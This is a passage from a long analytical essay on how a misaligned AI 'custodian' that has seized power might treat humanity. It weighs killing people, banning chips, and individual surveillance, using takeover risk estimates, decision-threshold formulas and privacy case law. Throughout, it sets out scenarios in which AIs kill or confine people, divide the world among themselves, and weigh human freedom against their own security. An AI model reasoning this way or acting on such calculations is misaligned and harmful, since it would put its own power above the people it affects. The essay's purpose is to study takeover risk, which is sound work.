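This creates a timing problem for the argument about police. People are most dangerous to a custodian while it is weak, which is also when it has the fewest chips and robots to watch them with. Once it has built up its industry, it can easily supply several guards per person but needs them less, because anything people built would start much further behind. Policing can protect only the people who are still alive when the custodian has the resources for it.

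Instead of killing people, a weak custodian could confiscate their most powerful computers. It would impose this blanket restriction because it didn't yet have the resources to enforce a narrower one, and in principle it could lift the ban once it had a good enough monitor.

Competition among AIs could make even a small loss of time or resources matter. Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A lone AI that delays its growth by a month to spare people loses almost nothing, because nobody else will take the resources in the meantime. But if two AIs are racing and each can double its industry every ten days, one that loses a month will face a competitor eight times its size, which may be able to destroy it. Christiano thought that even a lead of a couple of days could win one side a much larger share of everything. An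 AI in such a race can't use the chips that watch humans against its competitor.

Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, and attributed the difference to how easily a single AI could gain a decisive advantage. Policing would be easiest to support in Soares's forecast, since an AI with no serious competitors could devote resources to it almost immediately. But people die in that forecast because the AI doesn't care about them, so reducing the resources needed for guards wouldn't save them. That reduction could matter more in Christiano's forecast, where some AIs might spare people if doing so didn't put the AIs at a disadvantage.

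Several AIs might also reach an agreement. Commenters under the post pointed out that AIs could divide the world among themselves and leave humans out, and that colonial powers constantly fought each other but still conquered other peoples. After such a bargain, the AIs could pool their resources to run one police system. Until then, any of them might help people evade a competitor's monitor, and the custodian would face human opponents with superhuman advice.

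### What cheap policing would do for survival

Ryan Greenblatt's estimates show how many lives might be at stake. Under Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. In a later edit, Greenblatt lowered the 50% to about 20%, and gave a 40% chance that a takeover would kill more than half of people. Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research put the chance of extinction at 25% and break the risk down by cause.

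Industrial growth is the largest cause of death. It could kill people by boiling the oceans or by dismantling the biosphere for materials, and Greenblatt gives it a 15% chance of causing extinction and expects it to kill about 30% of people on average. The AI might also actively want to kill people, or to change them so drastically that it amounts to killing them, which adds a 4% chance of extinction. If industrial growth hasn't already wiped everyone out, Greenblatt expects the struggle for power to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

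A monitor could directly reduce only some of the deaths in that last group, because the group includes people who die in the fighting as well as people the AI kills afterward to make its position safer. It also wouldn't prevent deaths caused by the oceans heating up. On Greenblatt's figures, policing that was reliable and took few resources would remove one motive for killing people but leave most of the danger.

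The industrial figure depends mainly on the AI's motives. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. This gives roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. A slight motive might not be enough if the AI was impatient or racing other AIs. The AI might also neglect the task, since people and organisations almost never do a good job of things that take few resources but are very low priorities. Greenblatt thinks an AI might be better placed to attend to such things during a huge industrial expansion, but isn't sure.

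The same weakness could affect freedom. A custodian might mildly prefer to let the meteorologist run her storm model but never build guards good enough to make that safe. It could also satisfy a slight wish to keep people alive without letting them live full lives. Greenblatt notes that it might destroy the biosphere and house the survivors in a shelter, where policing everyone would take very few resources because there would be so little for them to do.

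Others reject the 85% estimate. One reader of the notes accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10% to 15%. Soares, who posts as So8res, replied that any weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted, so that the people who already exist wouldn't be the best way to satisfy them. Soares expects humanity to end up, at best, as something like zoo animals. Estimates of watts or tokens can't narrow the gap between 85% and 15% because the disagreement is about what an AI would want.

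There is also a reason to doubt that an AI would kill billions of people and let billions more live. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back as hard as they could, and a custodian that had been willing just to monitor them might then decide to kill them all. If so, most takeovers would leave either nearly everyone alive or nobody. People would be easiest to police if they still had something to lose, so the custodian would have a practical reason not to make their lives unbearable.

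### Limits on particular abilities

Guards would use so little of a powerful custodian's resources that the burden of watching individuals would not force it to kill people or ban whole technologies. But the custodian would still need a motive to provide them. When every option takes so few resources, very small preferences decide the matter, as Christiano pointed out. A slight preference for simple rules could be one of them.

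A custodian could also choose something between killing people and guarding each of them. Humans put up fences rather than exterminate every animal that might hurt them, and they vaccinate against diseases without wiping out every organism that carries them. A custodian could likewise ban only a few dangerous technologies, as Bales suggested. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because humans eradicated smallpox once they knew how, and no animal behind a fence could build a superintelligence. But it shows that Soares's footnote leaves out an option that could be easier than pervasive monitoring and far less drastic than killing everyone.

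That option also weakens the case for personal guards. Only a small number of factories can make the most advanced chips, so a custodian that controlled those factories and destroyed the existing chips could make a rival AI very hard to build. It would need to watch some buildings instead of eight billion people, and it wouldn't have to listen to anyone's conversations or judge what anyone intended. The meteorologist would keep her letters private but would lose her storm model.

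## The case that an indifferent custodian would restrict broadly

A custodian that could stop a rival AI by controlling chip factories would let the meteorologist run her storm model only if it thought it worth checking whether she was harmless. That depends on how it weighs the risk of leaving a dangerous person free against the harm of restricting a harmless one.

### The threshold for restricting someone

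*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out a standard rule in computer science for such decisions. Software that sorts cases into classes should choose the class with the lowest expected loss, given how likely each class is to be correct.

Suppose the monitor puts the probability that someone is dangerous at p. Leaving a dangerous person free costs the custodian L, restricting a harmless person costs it c, and correct decisions cost it nothing. The expected cost of leaving this person free is pL, and the expected cost of restricting them is (1 − p)c. Restriction is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

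p > c / (c + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same formula and notes that the threshold is 50% when the two mistakes are equally bad. If missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, the threshold is below 50%, and it can make sense to restrict people who are probably harmless.

Banks already do something similar. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. If a fraudulent payment would cost the bank $9,900 and refusing an honest customer would cost it $100 in lost business, the bank should refuse any payment with more than a 1% chance of fraud, including one that is 98% likely to be honest.

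Wikipedia has the opposite problem, because wrongly rejecting a good edit does more harm than missing some vandalism. When a wrongful rejection counted as more than 30 times as bad, the best threshold in the paper's tests rose to 100% and the filter became useless for telling edits apart. For a custodian that cares very little about people, the threshold can be so low that everyone is above it, which also makes the filter useless.

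One of Bostrom's examples implies a threshold for human governments. He expects that if anyone could make a nuclear bomb and a few cities had already been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If nothing distinguished those 101 prisoners, each would have a 1-in-101 chance of being the plotter, just under 1%. People who accept this must think that missing a plotter is at least 100 times as bad as imprisoning an innocent person. If c is the harm of imprisoning an innocent person and missing a plotter is 100 times as bad, imprisonment is justified above a probability of c / (c + 100c), or 1/101. Bostrom also mentions imprisoning anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city.

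A 1% threshold is much higher than the formula gives for a large attack. If an attack would kill a million people and imprisoning someone is a tenth as bad as killing them, L is ten million times c and the threshold is about one in ten million. A public that refused to go below 1% would have to consider imprisonment far worse than this assumes, or hold a principle that the formula omits, such as not punishing people for things they haven't done. An indifferent custodian would not have either reason to stop at 1%.

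Milder restrictions can also cover more people. Bostrom suggests that a government might keep people it only weakly suspects away from dangerous equipment, or require only the people on a long list to wear freedom tags. Such measures lower c and therefore the threshold. If L is 10,000 and a prison term has a c of 100, the threshold is about 1%. For a ban on buying advanced chips with a c of 1, it is about 0.01%, so the ban would cover many people who fall below the threshold for prison.

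### Slight concern and no concern

Suppose 800 of the world's eight billion people would build a rival AI if they could, a base rate of one in ten million. Suppose also that the custodian counts each one it misses as a loss of a billion units. The table shows how accurate the monitor would have to be for the custodian to leave unflagged people free, assuming false alarms are rare.

| Cost to the custodian of restricting one harmless person (c) | Threshold | Sensitivity needed to leave unflagged people free |
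|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one in a million | none, because the base rate is already below the threshold |
| 1 | one in a billion | more than 99% |
| 0.001 | one in a trillion | more than 99.999% |
| 0 | zero | no figure short of 100% is enough |

With the second row's figures, a monitor with a sensitivity of 99.9% and a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would flag about 800,000 harmless people and all but about one of the 800 dangerous ones. An unflagged person would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of being dangerous, well below the threshold, so the custodian would leave almost eight billion people unrestricted. A flagged person would have about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, a million times the threshold, so the custodian would restrict them even though they are almost certainly harmless.

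A monitor with 90% sensitivity would catch nine plotters out of ten, but an unflagged person would still have a one-in-100-million chance of being dangerous. That is ten times the threshold, so the custodian would restrict everyone, as it would at 50% sensitivity. In this example, raising sensitivity from 90% to 99.9% would free nearly everybody.

In the last row, no such improvement helps. A better monitor might lower the probability that the meteorologist is dangerous from one in ten billion to one in ten trillion, but restricting her would still reduce the risk slightly, and the custodian would lose nothing by doing it. If a perfect monitor lowered the probability to zero, the custodian would have no reason to prefer restricting her or leaving her free.

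This assumes that restrictions take no effort to enforce. If enforcing one takes effort e per person, the threshold becomes (c + e) / (c + L). Even a custodian with no concern for people would then leave someone alone if the chance of danger was below e/L. For example, it wouldn't station a robot beside every piano to stop people from playing. People therefore have some protection from an indifferent custodian, but only where restricting them takes much effort. If demolishing the chip factories took 8,000 units of effort, that would be a millionth of a unit per person, and the threshold would fall to one in a million billion.

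### Comparing whole policies

A custodian would also have to count the cost of the monitor itself, so it would compare the total cost of each policy. Under targeted restriction, it pays for monitoring (M) and still faces an expected loss from the dangerous people it misses (R₁). Under a blanket restriction, it pays for enforcement (E), faces an expected loss from people who get around the ban (R₂), and bears the human cost (H), which is the harm to harmless people to the extent that the custodian cares about it. Leaving out the much smaller harm from false alarms, targeted restriction is the better choice for the custodian only if

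M + R₁ < E + R₂ + H.

The following figures are invented, and each unit could be a billionth of the custodian's resources.

| Situation | Targeted restriction (M + R₁) | Blanket restriction (E + R₂ + H) | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concern; the custodian removes the factories | 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | Blanket |
| Slight concern; the same ban | 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 + 1 + 10 = 12 | Targeted |
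| Slight concern; the same ban; a worse monitor | 5 + 20 = 25 | 1 + 1 + 10 = 12 | Blanket |
| No concern; the ban requires house-to-house searches | 5 + 3 = 8 | 8 + 1 + 0 = 9 | Targeted |

In the first row, an indifferent custodian would still choose the ban even if monitoring took no resources, because targeted restriction would come to 3 and the ban to 2. For targeted restriction to do better, the monitor would also have to miss fewer dangerous people. In the last row, the custodian chooses targeted restriction because the ban is so hard to enforce. The case for broad restriction therefore requires both an AI that doesn't care about people's freedom and a blanket measure that is easy to carry out.

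Removing advanced computing may be such a measure. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* responds to a documentary that offered a choice between a government that spies on everyone and terrorists who kill billions with biological weapons. The essay recommends that humans instead get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. According to a research abstract quoted in *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, hardware is an easier target than data or algorithms because inspectors can detect computing power, measure it and deny people access to it.

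In the essay, removing the chips is a way to avoid mass surveillance. It would also spare an indifferent custodian the work of distinguishing one chip owner from another.

The custodian could go much further and destroy all human technological infrastructure. One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that this would be easier than killing everyone, since eight billion "cavemen" were unlikely to build a superintelligence soon. The commenter added that it might be just as bad for most people, who need global supply chains to survive. An AI with no concern for them would consider the work needed to destroy the infrastructure, but not the famine that followed.

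### Why the custodian would leave a safety margin

*To do or not to do* (2021) notes that the threshold formula requires calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank cases. If the monitor is calibrated, then, for example, about one in a thousand of the people it gives a 0.1% chance of being dangerous are dangerous. A monitor could correctly rank the meteorologist as less suspicious than her neighbour and still be wrong about both probabilities by a factor of a thousand.

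Very small probabilities are hard to check. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a billion cleared people are dangerous, the custodian would need to sample about three billion of them at random and find that none was dangerous. That would require knowing whether any of them was hiding a plot, which is what the monitor was built to determine.

The monitor might also have a flaw that affects every judgment it makes. Bostrom argues that when an analysis finds a risk negligible, a hidden mistake in the analysis can be far more likely than the harm it assessed. His example is Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test that was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted.

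Suppose the monitor puts the meteorologist's chance of being dangerous at one in a trillion, but there is a 2% chance that someone has secretly disabled it. If it is disabled, its verdicts carry no information, and her chance of being dangerous is the base rate of one in ten million. That possibility alone adds a risk of two in a billion, twice the threshold for a custodian with a c of 1, so the custodian restricts her. It would have to be about 99% sure that the monitor worked before it left her alone, however low the monitor's estimate was.

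The two mistakes also differ in whether the custodian can correct them. It can lift an unnecessary ban next year, but it might never regain power it lost to a rival AI. This gives it a reason to restrict people first and investigate afterward. A custodian that cared somewhat about them would want to finish the investigation, since every year of delay would harm them, but an indifferent one could leave the ban in place forever.

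Small risks also add up over a long future. A custodian with a one-in-a-billion chance of being overthrown each year would have about a 99% chance of being overthrown in the Sun's remaining five billion years or so. The yearly risk would probably fall as the custodian grew stronger, so the true figure is likely lower. Still, an AI that planned that far ahead would have reason to worry about a risk that a human government would ignore.

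The custodian may also have to restrict more people if an attack can happen quickly. Bostrom says that whether a state could intercept an attack depends on how long the attack takes, how visible the preparations are, and whether the state can tell them apart from activities it doesn't want to prohibit. Suppose ten million people own powerful computers, 100,000 of them write software for training AI, and 1,000 of those start a large training run, ten of whom are building a rival. If a run takes three months, the custodian can wait until people start one and interfere with only those 1,000. If a run takes an hour and the custodian needs two hours to respond, it has to stop the 100,000 who write the software. If people can write the software too quickly for it to respond, it has to take computers away from all ten million.

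A monitor that could read intentions might identify the ten people before they started, in which case the custodian would no longer need this margin. But the custodian would then be relying on a prediction, and the earlier the prediction, the more time the people would have to change their minds.

### Bans also need monitors, and they make enemies

A ban may require monitoring too. In Bostrom's world of easy nuclear weapons, people would hide batteries before the authorities could seize them, and pieces of glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time. Governments would therefore need continuous digital monitoring to enforce a ban on these materials. If a custodian had to build a powerful monitor whichever policy it chose, the resources needed for monitoring would no longer count against targeted restriction. Letting harmless people keep their glass would then save the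 custodian the work of confiscating it.

This reply works for things that are everywhere. Advanced chips are more like enriched uranium, which is hard to make and comes from a few large facilities. A monitor that detects new chip factories could be much simpler than one that judges intentions, and the custodian could check its accuracy more easily. But if better methods made it possible to train a dangerous AI on ordinary home computers, computers would be like the glass in Bostrom's example, and a ban would require watching every home.

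Even with a superhumanly precise monitor, the custodian could also keep a ban on equipment. Anyone building a rival would then have to obtain forbidden equipment as well as conceal their intentions. An indifferent custodian would keep the ban whenever this extra safety mattered more to it than the effort of enforcement.

Broad restrictions might also create enemies, as Ćirković suggests surveillance does. The meteorologist might start wanting to overthrow the custodian only after it takes her computers.

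The danger new enemies pose to the custodian depends on what they can still do. If a ban makes ten times as many people want to build a rival AI but leaves each with a thousandth of their former chance of succeeding, the total risk falls to a hundredth of what it was. Resentment would matter much more if the ban left people with usable computers, or if the custodian needed their cooperation.

Human rulers do need cooperation, but Bostrom suggests that an AI police force and robot workers could remove the threat of revolt and economic ruin that usually deters leaders from mass killing. The same technologies would weaken the motive for killing, since the police could keep order without it and automation could make everyone prosperous for a small share of national income. This weaker motive gives some hope for people's survival and comfort but much less for their freedom, because a ruler could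 provide food, housing and entertainment without returning anyone's computers.

### How much concern would be enough

As Christiano argued, even a tiny preference might decide the matter. A tiny preference means a small H in the comparison of policies, and it would be enough if targeted restriction added less than H in monitoring and risk.

Suppose the custodian considers the loss of everyone's advanced computing as bad as losing a trillionth of its own resources. If a rival AI could take everything the custodian has, the custodian would choose targeted restriction only if this added less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of such a defeat over its whole future. Christiano guessed that an advanced civilisation could keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it well below one in a billion. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything would be a thousand times too high. But if the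 inconvenience meant losing only a thousandth of its resources, a one-in-a-billion chance would make the expected loss exactly a trillionth, so any lower chance would be low enough for the custodian to choose targeted restriction.

A custodian with a concern of one part in a thousand could accept almost a one-in-a-thousand chance of total defeat, so it would need a much less accurate monitor than a custodian with a concern of one part in a trillion. "Slight concern" could mean either amount, and nobody knows which is more realistic.

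The custodian would also have to care about people's freedom. Soares expects an AI's weak preferences about humans to become distorted, and compares such an AI to people who decide to preserve the environment and then alter it to suit themselves, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. A custodian with similar preferences might want humans to be happy and find it convenient to remove their interest in computing.

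Another commenter under Soares's post expected AIs to respect the boundaries of beings who matter morally, including people they don't particularly care about. Such an AI might refuse to interfere with a harmless person even for a small gain in safety. The threshold formula doesn't describe this AI, because it would be following a rule rather than weighing c against L. But even this commenter thought humanity might get only "some virtual world in a tiny corner of existence", where people could be free from interference but have nowhere to build anything.

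### An AI that profits from human work

The last reply doesn't depend on the AI caring about humans. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson considers an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, and the AI can trade for it or steal it.

If a government can punish theft with less harm to itself than the theft would cause, its threat to punish is credible and the AI trades instead of stealing. If the AI is too strong to punish but other AIs are nearby, people can flee to one that takes less, so the first AI has a reason to limit what it takes. A custodian with no rivals faces neither constraint. Thompson argues that it would still hold back because of its "encompassing interest", an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. A ruler who expects to keep taking a share of everything people produce loses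 income by ruining them.

In the model, stealing everything gives the AI S now, but people then have little reason to produce more, so it gets only a smaller amount, s, in each later period. Taxing them gives it T every period. T is less than S but more than s. The AI multiplies income by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, for each period it has to wait. Taxing forever is worth T / (1 − δ) and stealing is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

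δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI taxes people when δ is at least two-thirds. At a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing 190. At 0.5, stealing is worth 110 and taxing 80. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, and so to have a high δ, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

Thompson suggests that such a ruler might even limit its own power by committing to a fixed tax schedule, a limit on the share it takes, or due process before it takes anything, because people produce more when they expect to keep some of what they make. Even if it enslaved them, it would provide healthcare and education whenever these raised output enough.

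Lost output can take the place of sympathy in the threshold formula. If restricting a harmless person would lose the custodian one unit of zinc, c is 1 whether or not the custodian cares about her, and it would leave her unrestricted if the monitor put the probability that she is dangerous below one in a billion. But this protects only activities that add to the custodian's output. The custodian would let the meteorologist keep her storm model if the forecasts saved zinc shipments, but could take it away if it was a hobby.

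Thompson's model of a single dominant AI also leaves out the danger that would make a custodian restrict people. Humans have no moves in it, so they can't build a rival, although the version with competing AIs shows why they would want one. Suppose the custodian's whole position is worth a million units and productive people add a one-in-10,000 chance each year of losing it. The expected loss is 100 units a year, more than the 40 it collects in tax. A patient custodian would value the tax more, but it would also give more weight to the years of power it might lose. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* notes that mutually beneficial relationships often arise between groups that pose no threat to each other, but productive people do pose a threat to the custodian.

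People might still bargain by refusing to work. In another version of Thompson's model, the AI has only one chance to deal with them, and they threaten to produce just enough for themselves. A patient enough AI then pays for zinc before they produce it. If a future delivery is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6, it pays as long as it values a delayed delivery at least 60% as much as an immediate one. People could use the same threat against a ban on computing if the custodian needed what they made.

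All of this fails if human output is worthless to the AI. Thompson answers that, because of comparative advantage, even an AI that is better than people at everything may prefer to leave zinc mining to them and spend its own time on harder work, such as interstellar engineering. This holds only if the AI has something better to do and no more efficient way to get zinc. If a miner produces one tonne a day and the same land and energy could run a robot that produces five, the AI gains four tonnes a day by replacing the miner.

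Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people, and suggests that people could pay it to reduce any harm it caused them. Their incentive to pay would grow with the harm. But they would need to have something the AI wanted, and an AI that ran its own mines would lose nothing by closing human-run mines.

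## The case that observation without interference harms no one

Suppose the custodian restricts only dangerous activity. The meteorologist runs her storm model for the rest of her life, and the monitor reads everything she writes. On one view, she has lost nothing, because the custodian never acts on what the monitor reads.

Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge, applied this view to much simpler machines in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005). Americans had just learned that the National Security Agency was conducting electronic surveillance of citizens outside the framework of the law on foreign intelligence. Posner argued that the programme did not seriously threaten civil liberties. Computers first sifted the data for names, addresses and phone numbers that might have intelligence value. He reasoned that this sifting could not invade anyone's privacy because a computer "is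 not a sentient being", and that it protected privacy by keeping intelligence officers from reading most of the messages.

Officers would still read the messages that contained clues to a threat. Posner thought the only valid objection to this was that officials might use what they learned to blackmail or intimidate political opponents. He thought this unlikely because the American government leaked so much that the public would soon find out. TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law, called his argument startling and troublesome the same day, and described it as a call to watch citizens whether or not anyone suspected them. Posner had openly accepted watching people who were not suspected, because a terrorist's innocent neighbour may know something useful without realising it.

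His point about sentience might help people under a custodian, but his point about leaks doesn't, because they have no free press or opposition party to expose the custodian.

### Dogs that detect only contraband

American courts reached a similar conclusion about drug-sniffing dogs. In *United States v. Place*, a 1983 U.S. Supreme Court case, agents at a New York airport took two suitcases from Raymond Place, who had refused to let them search his luggage. A dog reacted to the smaller suitcase. The agents got a warrant after the weekend and found 1,125 grams of cocaine.

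The Supreme Court held that the sniff was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures. Nobody had to open the bag, Place's harmless belongings stayed hidden, and the agents learned only whether the bag contained narcotics. Place still won his case, because the agents had interfered with his luggage by keeping it for 90 minutes without good enough grounds.

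In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to traffic stops. While one state trooper wrote a driver a warning for speeding, another walked a dog around the car. The dog alerted at the trunk, where the officers found marijuana. The justices ruled six to two that the dog sniff was lawful. They reasoned that nobody has a legitimate interest in possessing contraband, so a method that reveals only contraband does not intrude on any legitimate privacy interest. They contrasted the dog with a thermal imager, which shows the heat coming from a house. An imager can detect the lamps of someone growing marijuana, but it can also show what time somebody takes a bath, and in 2001 the Court had ruled that using one on a home was a search.

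Justice David Souter dissented, calling the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction". One dog in earlier cases had been right only 71% of the time. A study that Illinois cited as proof of reliability found false positives 12.5% to 60% of the time in artificial tests. An officer who trusts a mistaken dog opens the trunk and sees everything in it, so Souter considered the sniff the first step of an ordinary search. He also feared that police would start sweeping whole parking garages.

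In *Smart Surveillance*, the legal scholar Ric Simmons agrees with Garfinkel that better technology can sometimes add security without significant loss of privacy. He criticises courts for assuming that more of one must mean less of the other.

### The unopened diary

Philosophers disagree about whether a person loses privacy when she can no longer control who gets her information (the control account) or only when somebody actually gets it (the access account). *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?* (Menges, 2020) discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a neighbour who invents a device for seeing through walls. Closing the door no longer stops him from seeing in, but Thomson held that he violates nobody's right to privacy until he points the device at their house.

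Kevin Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends the access account with the example of a man who leaves his diary in a coffee shop. Half an hour later, he finds it on the table of a stranger, who has kept it safe and hasn't opened it. He had no control over the diary during that time, but Macnish thinks he lost no privacy. Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting emails and phone records in bulk. On the access account, the agencies invaded someone's privacy only when an analyst looked at that person's data.

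Macnish does not conclude that the collection was harmless. In another version of the story, the stranger never opens the diary but guesses from its owner's face that it contains a scandal, and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. The owner has kept his privacy, but he is worse off than if the stranger had read every page and done nothing. The access account therefore supports the claim that unread data involves no loss of privacy, which is narrower than the claim that nobody has been harmed.

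A thought experiment that Menges borrows from the free will debate is even closer to the custodian's world. A neurosurgeon called Black secretly puts a chip in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any inclination to vote for a candidate Black opposes, the chip will change his mind. Jones decides for his own reasons to vote the way Black wants, so the chip only monitors him. The vote still seems to be Jones's own, even though he couldn't have voted otherwise. Philosophers continue to argue about this.

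The meteorologist would be in Jones's position. The custodian would stop her if she began to build a rival AI, but she never does, and her storm model is as much her own work as it would have been without a monitor. This is a good reason to think that her actions would still be her own under perfect targeted restriction, but it doesn't show that she would keep her privacy. On Menges's account, a person keeps her privacy as long as any information about her that reaches another agent comes from her, either because she chose to share it or in some similar way. The chip has to read Jones's inclinations before he has told anyone about them. If the chip's computer counts as an agent, he has lost his privacy even though his vote was free.

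### A life that goes on as before

Another argument needs no definition of privacy. Something harms the meteorologist only if it makes her life go worse, and it can do that only by changing her experiences, her options or her relationships. If the monitor changes none of these, it hasn't harmed her. Someone who says she has still lost her privacy must then explain why that loss matters.

According to an article in the magazine *The Point*, this kind of argument assumes that an invasion of privacy doesn't meaningfully affect a person's life if she never discovers it, and that privacy is valuable only as a means to other things. The article allows an exception to the first assumption for a conspiracy on the scale of *The Truman Show*, a film about a man whose whole town is secretly a television set. A custodian could run such a conspiracy. It might secretly discard the meteorologist's application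 for a job that would have taught her to design chips, and she would think it was lost in the post. But that would be interference, because it would change what she does, so someone who believes observation alone is harmless can also condemn it.

The claim about options is harder to defend, since she can't build a rival AI even if she changes her mind. A defender can answer that the custodian's readiness to use force removes this option, and that observation alone takes nothing away. Observation and force can be separated in principle, but in practice the custodian watches her to know when to use force.

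The argument also assumes that she doesn't know about the monitor or doesn't mind it. If she knows and it frightens her, the monitor has changed her experiences, and she may stop writing certain letters.

### Why a precise monitor can't be mindless

The computers Posner described searched for names and phone numbers. If the custodian searched for the phrase "training run" in the same way, it would flag the meteorologist, who trains storm models, and miss engineers who were building a superintelligence but avoided the phrase. To avoid both errors, the monitor would have to understand what their code does. It would also have to understand whether the meteorologist was joking when she told a friend that the custodian should be switched off.

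The monitor would learn about much more than dangerous activity. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an online essay, points out that AI can interpret what it records. An ordinary camera can pick up a person's heartbeat from slight changes in the colour of their face. In 2018, researchers trained a neural network to guess sexual orientation from dating photos, and it was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people. Half the people in the sample were gay, so random guessing would have scored 50%, and the result doesn't show how well the network would perform on a street. Critics attributed the result mainly to how people styled themselves, not to their facial features. Either way, the network detected something in the photos that most human viewers missed. A monitor able to infer a hidden plan to build a rival AI could probably infer many other secrets.

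Better detection would answer Souter's objection, because a monitor that made no mistakes would never cause anyone to open an innocent trunk. But it would also weaken the comparison with the dog. The Supreme Court distinguished the dog from the thermal imager because the imager could detect lawful activity, and almost everything a monitor of intentions observed would be lawful. It would detect when the meteorologist took her bath and why she had been crying in it. The understanding that reduced its false alarms would also make it more like the imager.

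The comparison to contraband also fits poorly. Drugs are illegal to possess, whereas a person who wants to build a rival AI may not have done anything yet. And in *Caballes*, an elected legislature had decided what was illegal, whereas a custodian forbids building a rival because it fears one. The meteorologist may reasonably think she has every right to keep such a plan private.

The access account has a similar problem, because the monitor reads every diary. Macnish assumed in the 2018 paper that the reader is human, and left open whether an automated system could also count as a reader. If it could, he wrote, the agencies had grossly violated privacy even on the access account, because their software had searched presumably all the data they collected. An access theorist might reply that only a reader who understands what it reads can diminish privacy. That would excuse a program that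 only matches keywords, but not a monitor that understands the text.

Ian Kerr (2019), in *Schrödinger's Robot*, argues that a machine can diminish privacy without consciousness or human-level thought if it can form reliable beliefs about people. He writes that some machines already could, and that they could also act on those beliefs automatically, in ways that affected people's opportunities. Kerr claims only that such machines reduce privacy, and leaves open when this is a harm or a wrong.

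Posner's point could still be literally true of a superhuman monitor, which might understand every letter without experiencing anything. It would then feel no amusement at the meteorologist, which would matter to her if she dreaded embarrassment. But the lack of experience wouldn't stop it from predicting which friends she would trust or whether she would resist if the custodian took her computers.

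### Not judging, forgetting and not caring

A defender can grant that the monitor understands everything and still argue that this is harmless, perhaps because the monitor doesn't judge people. Much of what people fear about strangers reading their letters is disapproval, and a monitor might feel none. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* suggests that greater knowledge of how many people are gay helped to make them more accepted, so exposure need not lead to condemnation. But the monitor would still have to judge whether each person was dangerous, and nearly anything could be evidence. It might not disapprove of an angry letter about the custodian, but the letter would raise its estimate of the probability that the writer was a threat. If the monitor also makes the decisions, she can lose the storm model because of that estimate.

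The monitor might instead immediately forget what it reads. This would prevent a later, more hostile custodian from searching through years of her letters. It would be as if the stranger in Macnish's story read the diary but couldn't use it for blackmail, so the owner would lose some privacy and keep his security. But forgetting makes detection worse, because the monitor could no longer piece together a plot that people discussed in fragments. Forgetting also does little good if the custodian can reread the letters later. And when the monitor and the custodian are one system, people have only its word that it has forgotten anything.

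The most plausible reply is that an AI would have no interest in what it learned. It would not look up a former girlfriend or sell a scandal to a newspaper. That protects people from prying for personal reasons, even if the monitor and the custodian are the same system. But an AI with no interest in the meteorologist's secrets may have no interest in her freedom either, in which case it would restrict her for the slightest gain in safety. Its indifference to her secrets would also end as soon as they became useful, for example if it needed her to cooperate and already knew which threat would work. Macnish notes that while people hold their own information, they decide whether to reveal it and suffer any harm that results. Once somebody else controls it, that person decides and can collect the benefits, while the harm falls on the people it describes.

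All three replies are stronger if the monitor is a separate system that reports only its verdict, as in Drexler's design. FindLaw's commentary on *Caballes* jokes that a drug dog's sniff reveals no other private information except perhaps to the dog, which doesn't pass it on to the officer. If the custodian is its own monitor, that separation is gone, because the system that decides what to restrict also has any private information the monitoring picks up.

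The welfare argument is the only one that doesn't need this separation, because it doesn't assume the monitor is ignorant. If the custodian reads every letter the meteorologist writes, never acts on any of them and never lets her find out, her days go exactly as they would have without the monitoring. To show that she has been harmed, a critic would have to find something that matters to her life besides her experiences, options and relationships, or argue that one of these has changed without her noticing.

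## The case that constant observation is itself a harm

The argument that the meteorologist's life goes on as before is most convincing if she never learns about the monitor. But she might know about it because the custodian announced it, or suspect it because of rumours. Most arguments that observation is itself a harm apply only if she knows or at least suspects. A few still apply if she has no idea, and those are the ones that answer the welfare argument directly.

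### Respect, and letters with a hidden reader

In his 1971 essay *Privacy, freedom, and respect for persons*, the philosopher Stanley Benn considers a couple who retire to the bushes. What they do there is private only if nobody sees them, so they can be wrong about whether it is private. Their private affairs are private in a different sense. Other people shouldn't try to find out about them without consent, and this remains true even if somebody does find out. Benn is interested in this second sense, whereas the dispute over Macnish's unopened diary was about whether anyone had read it.

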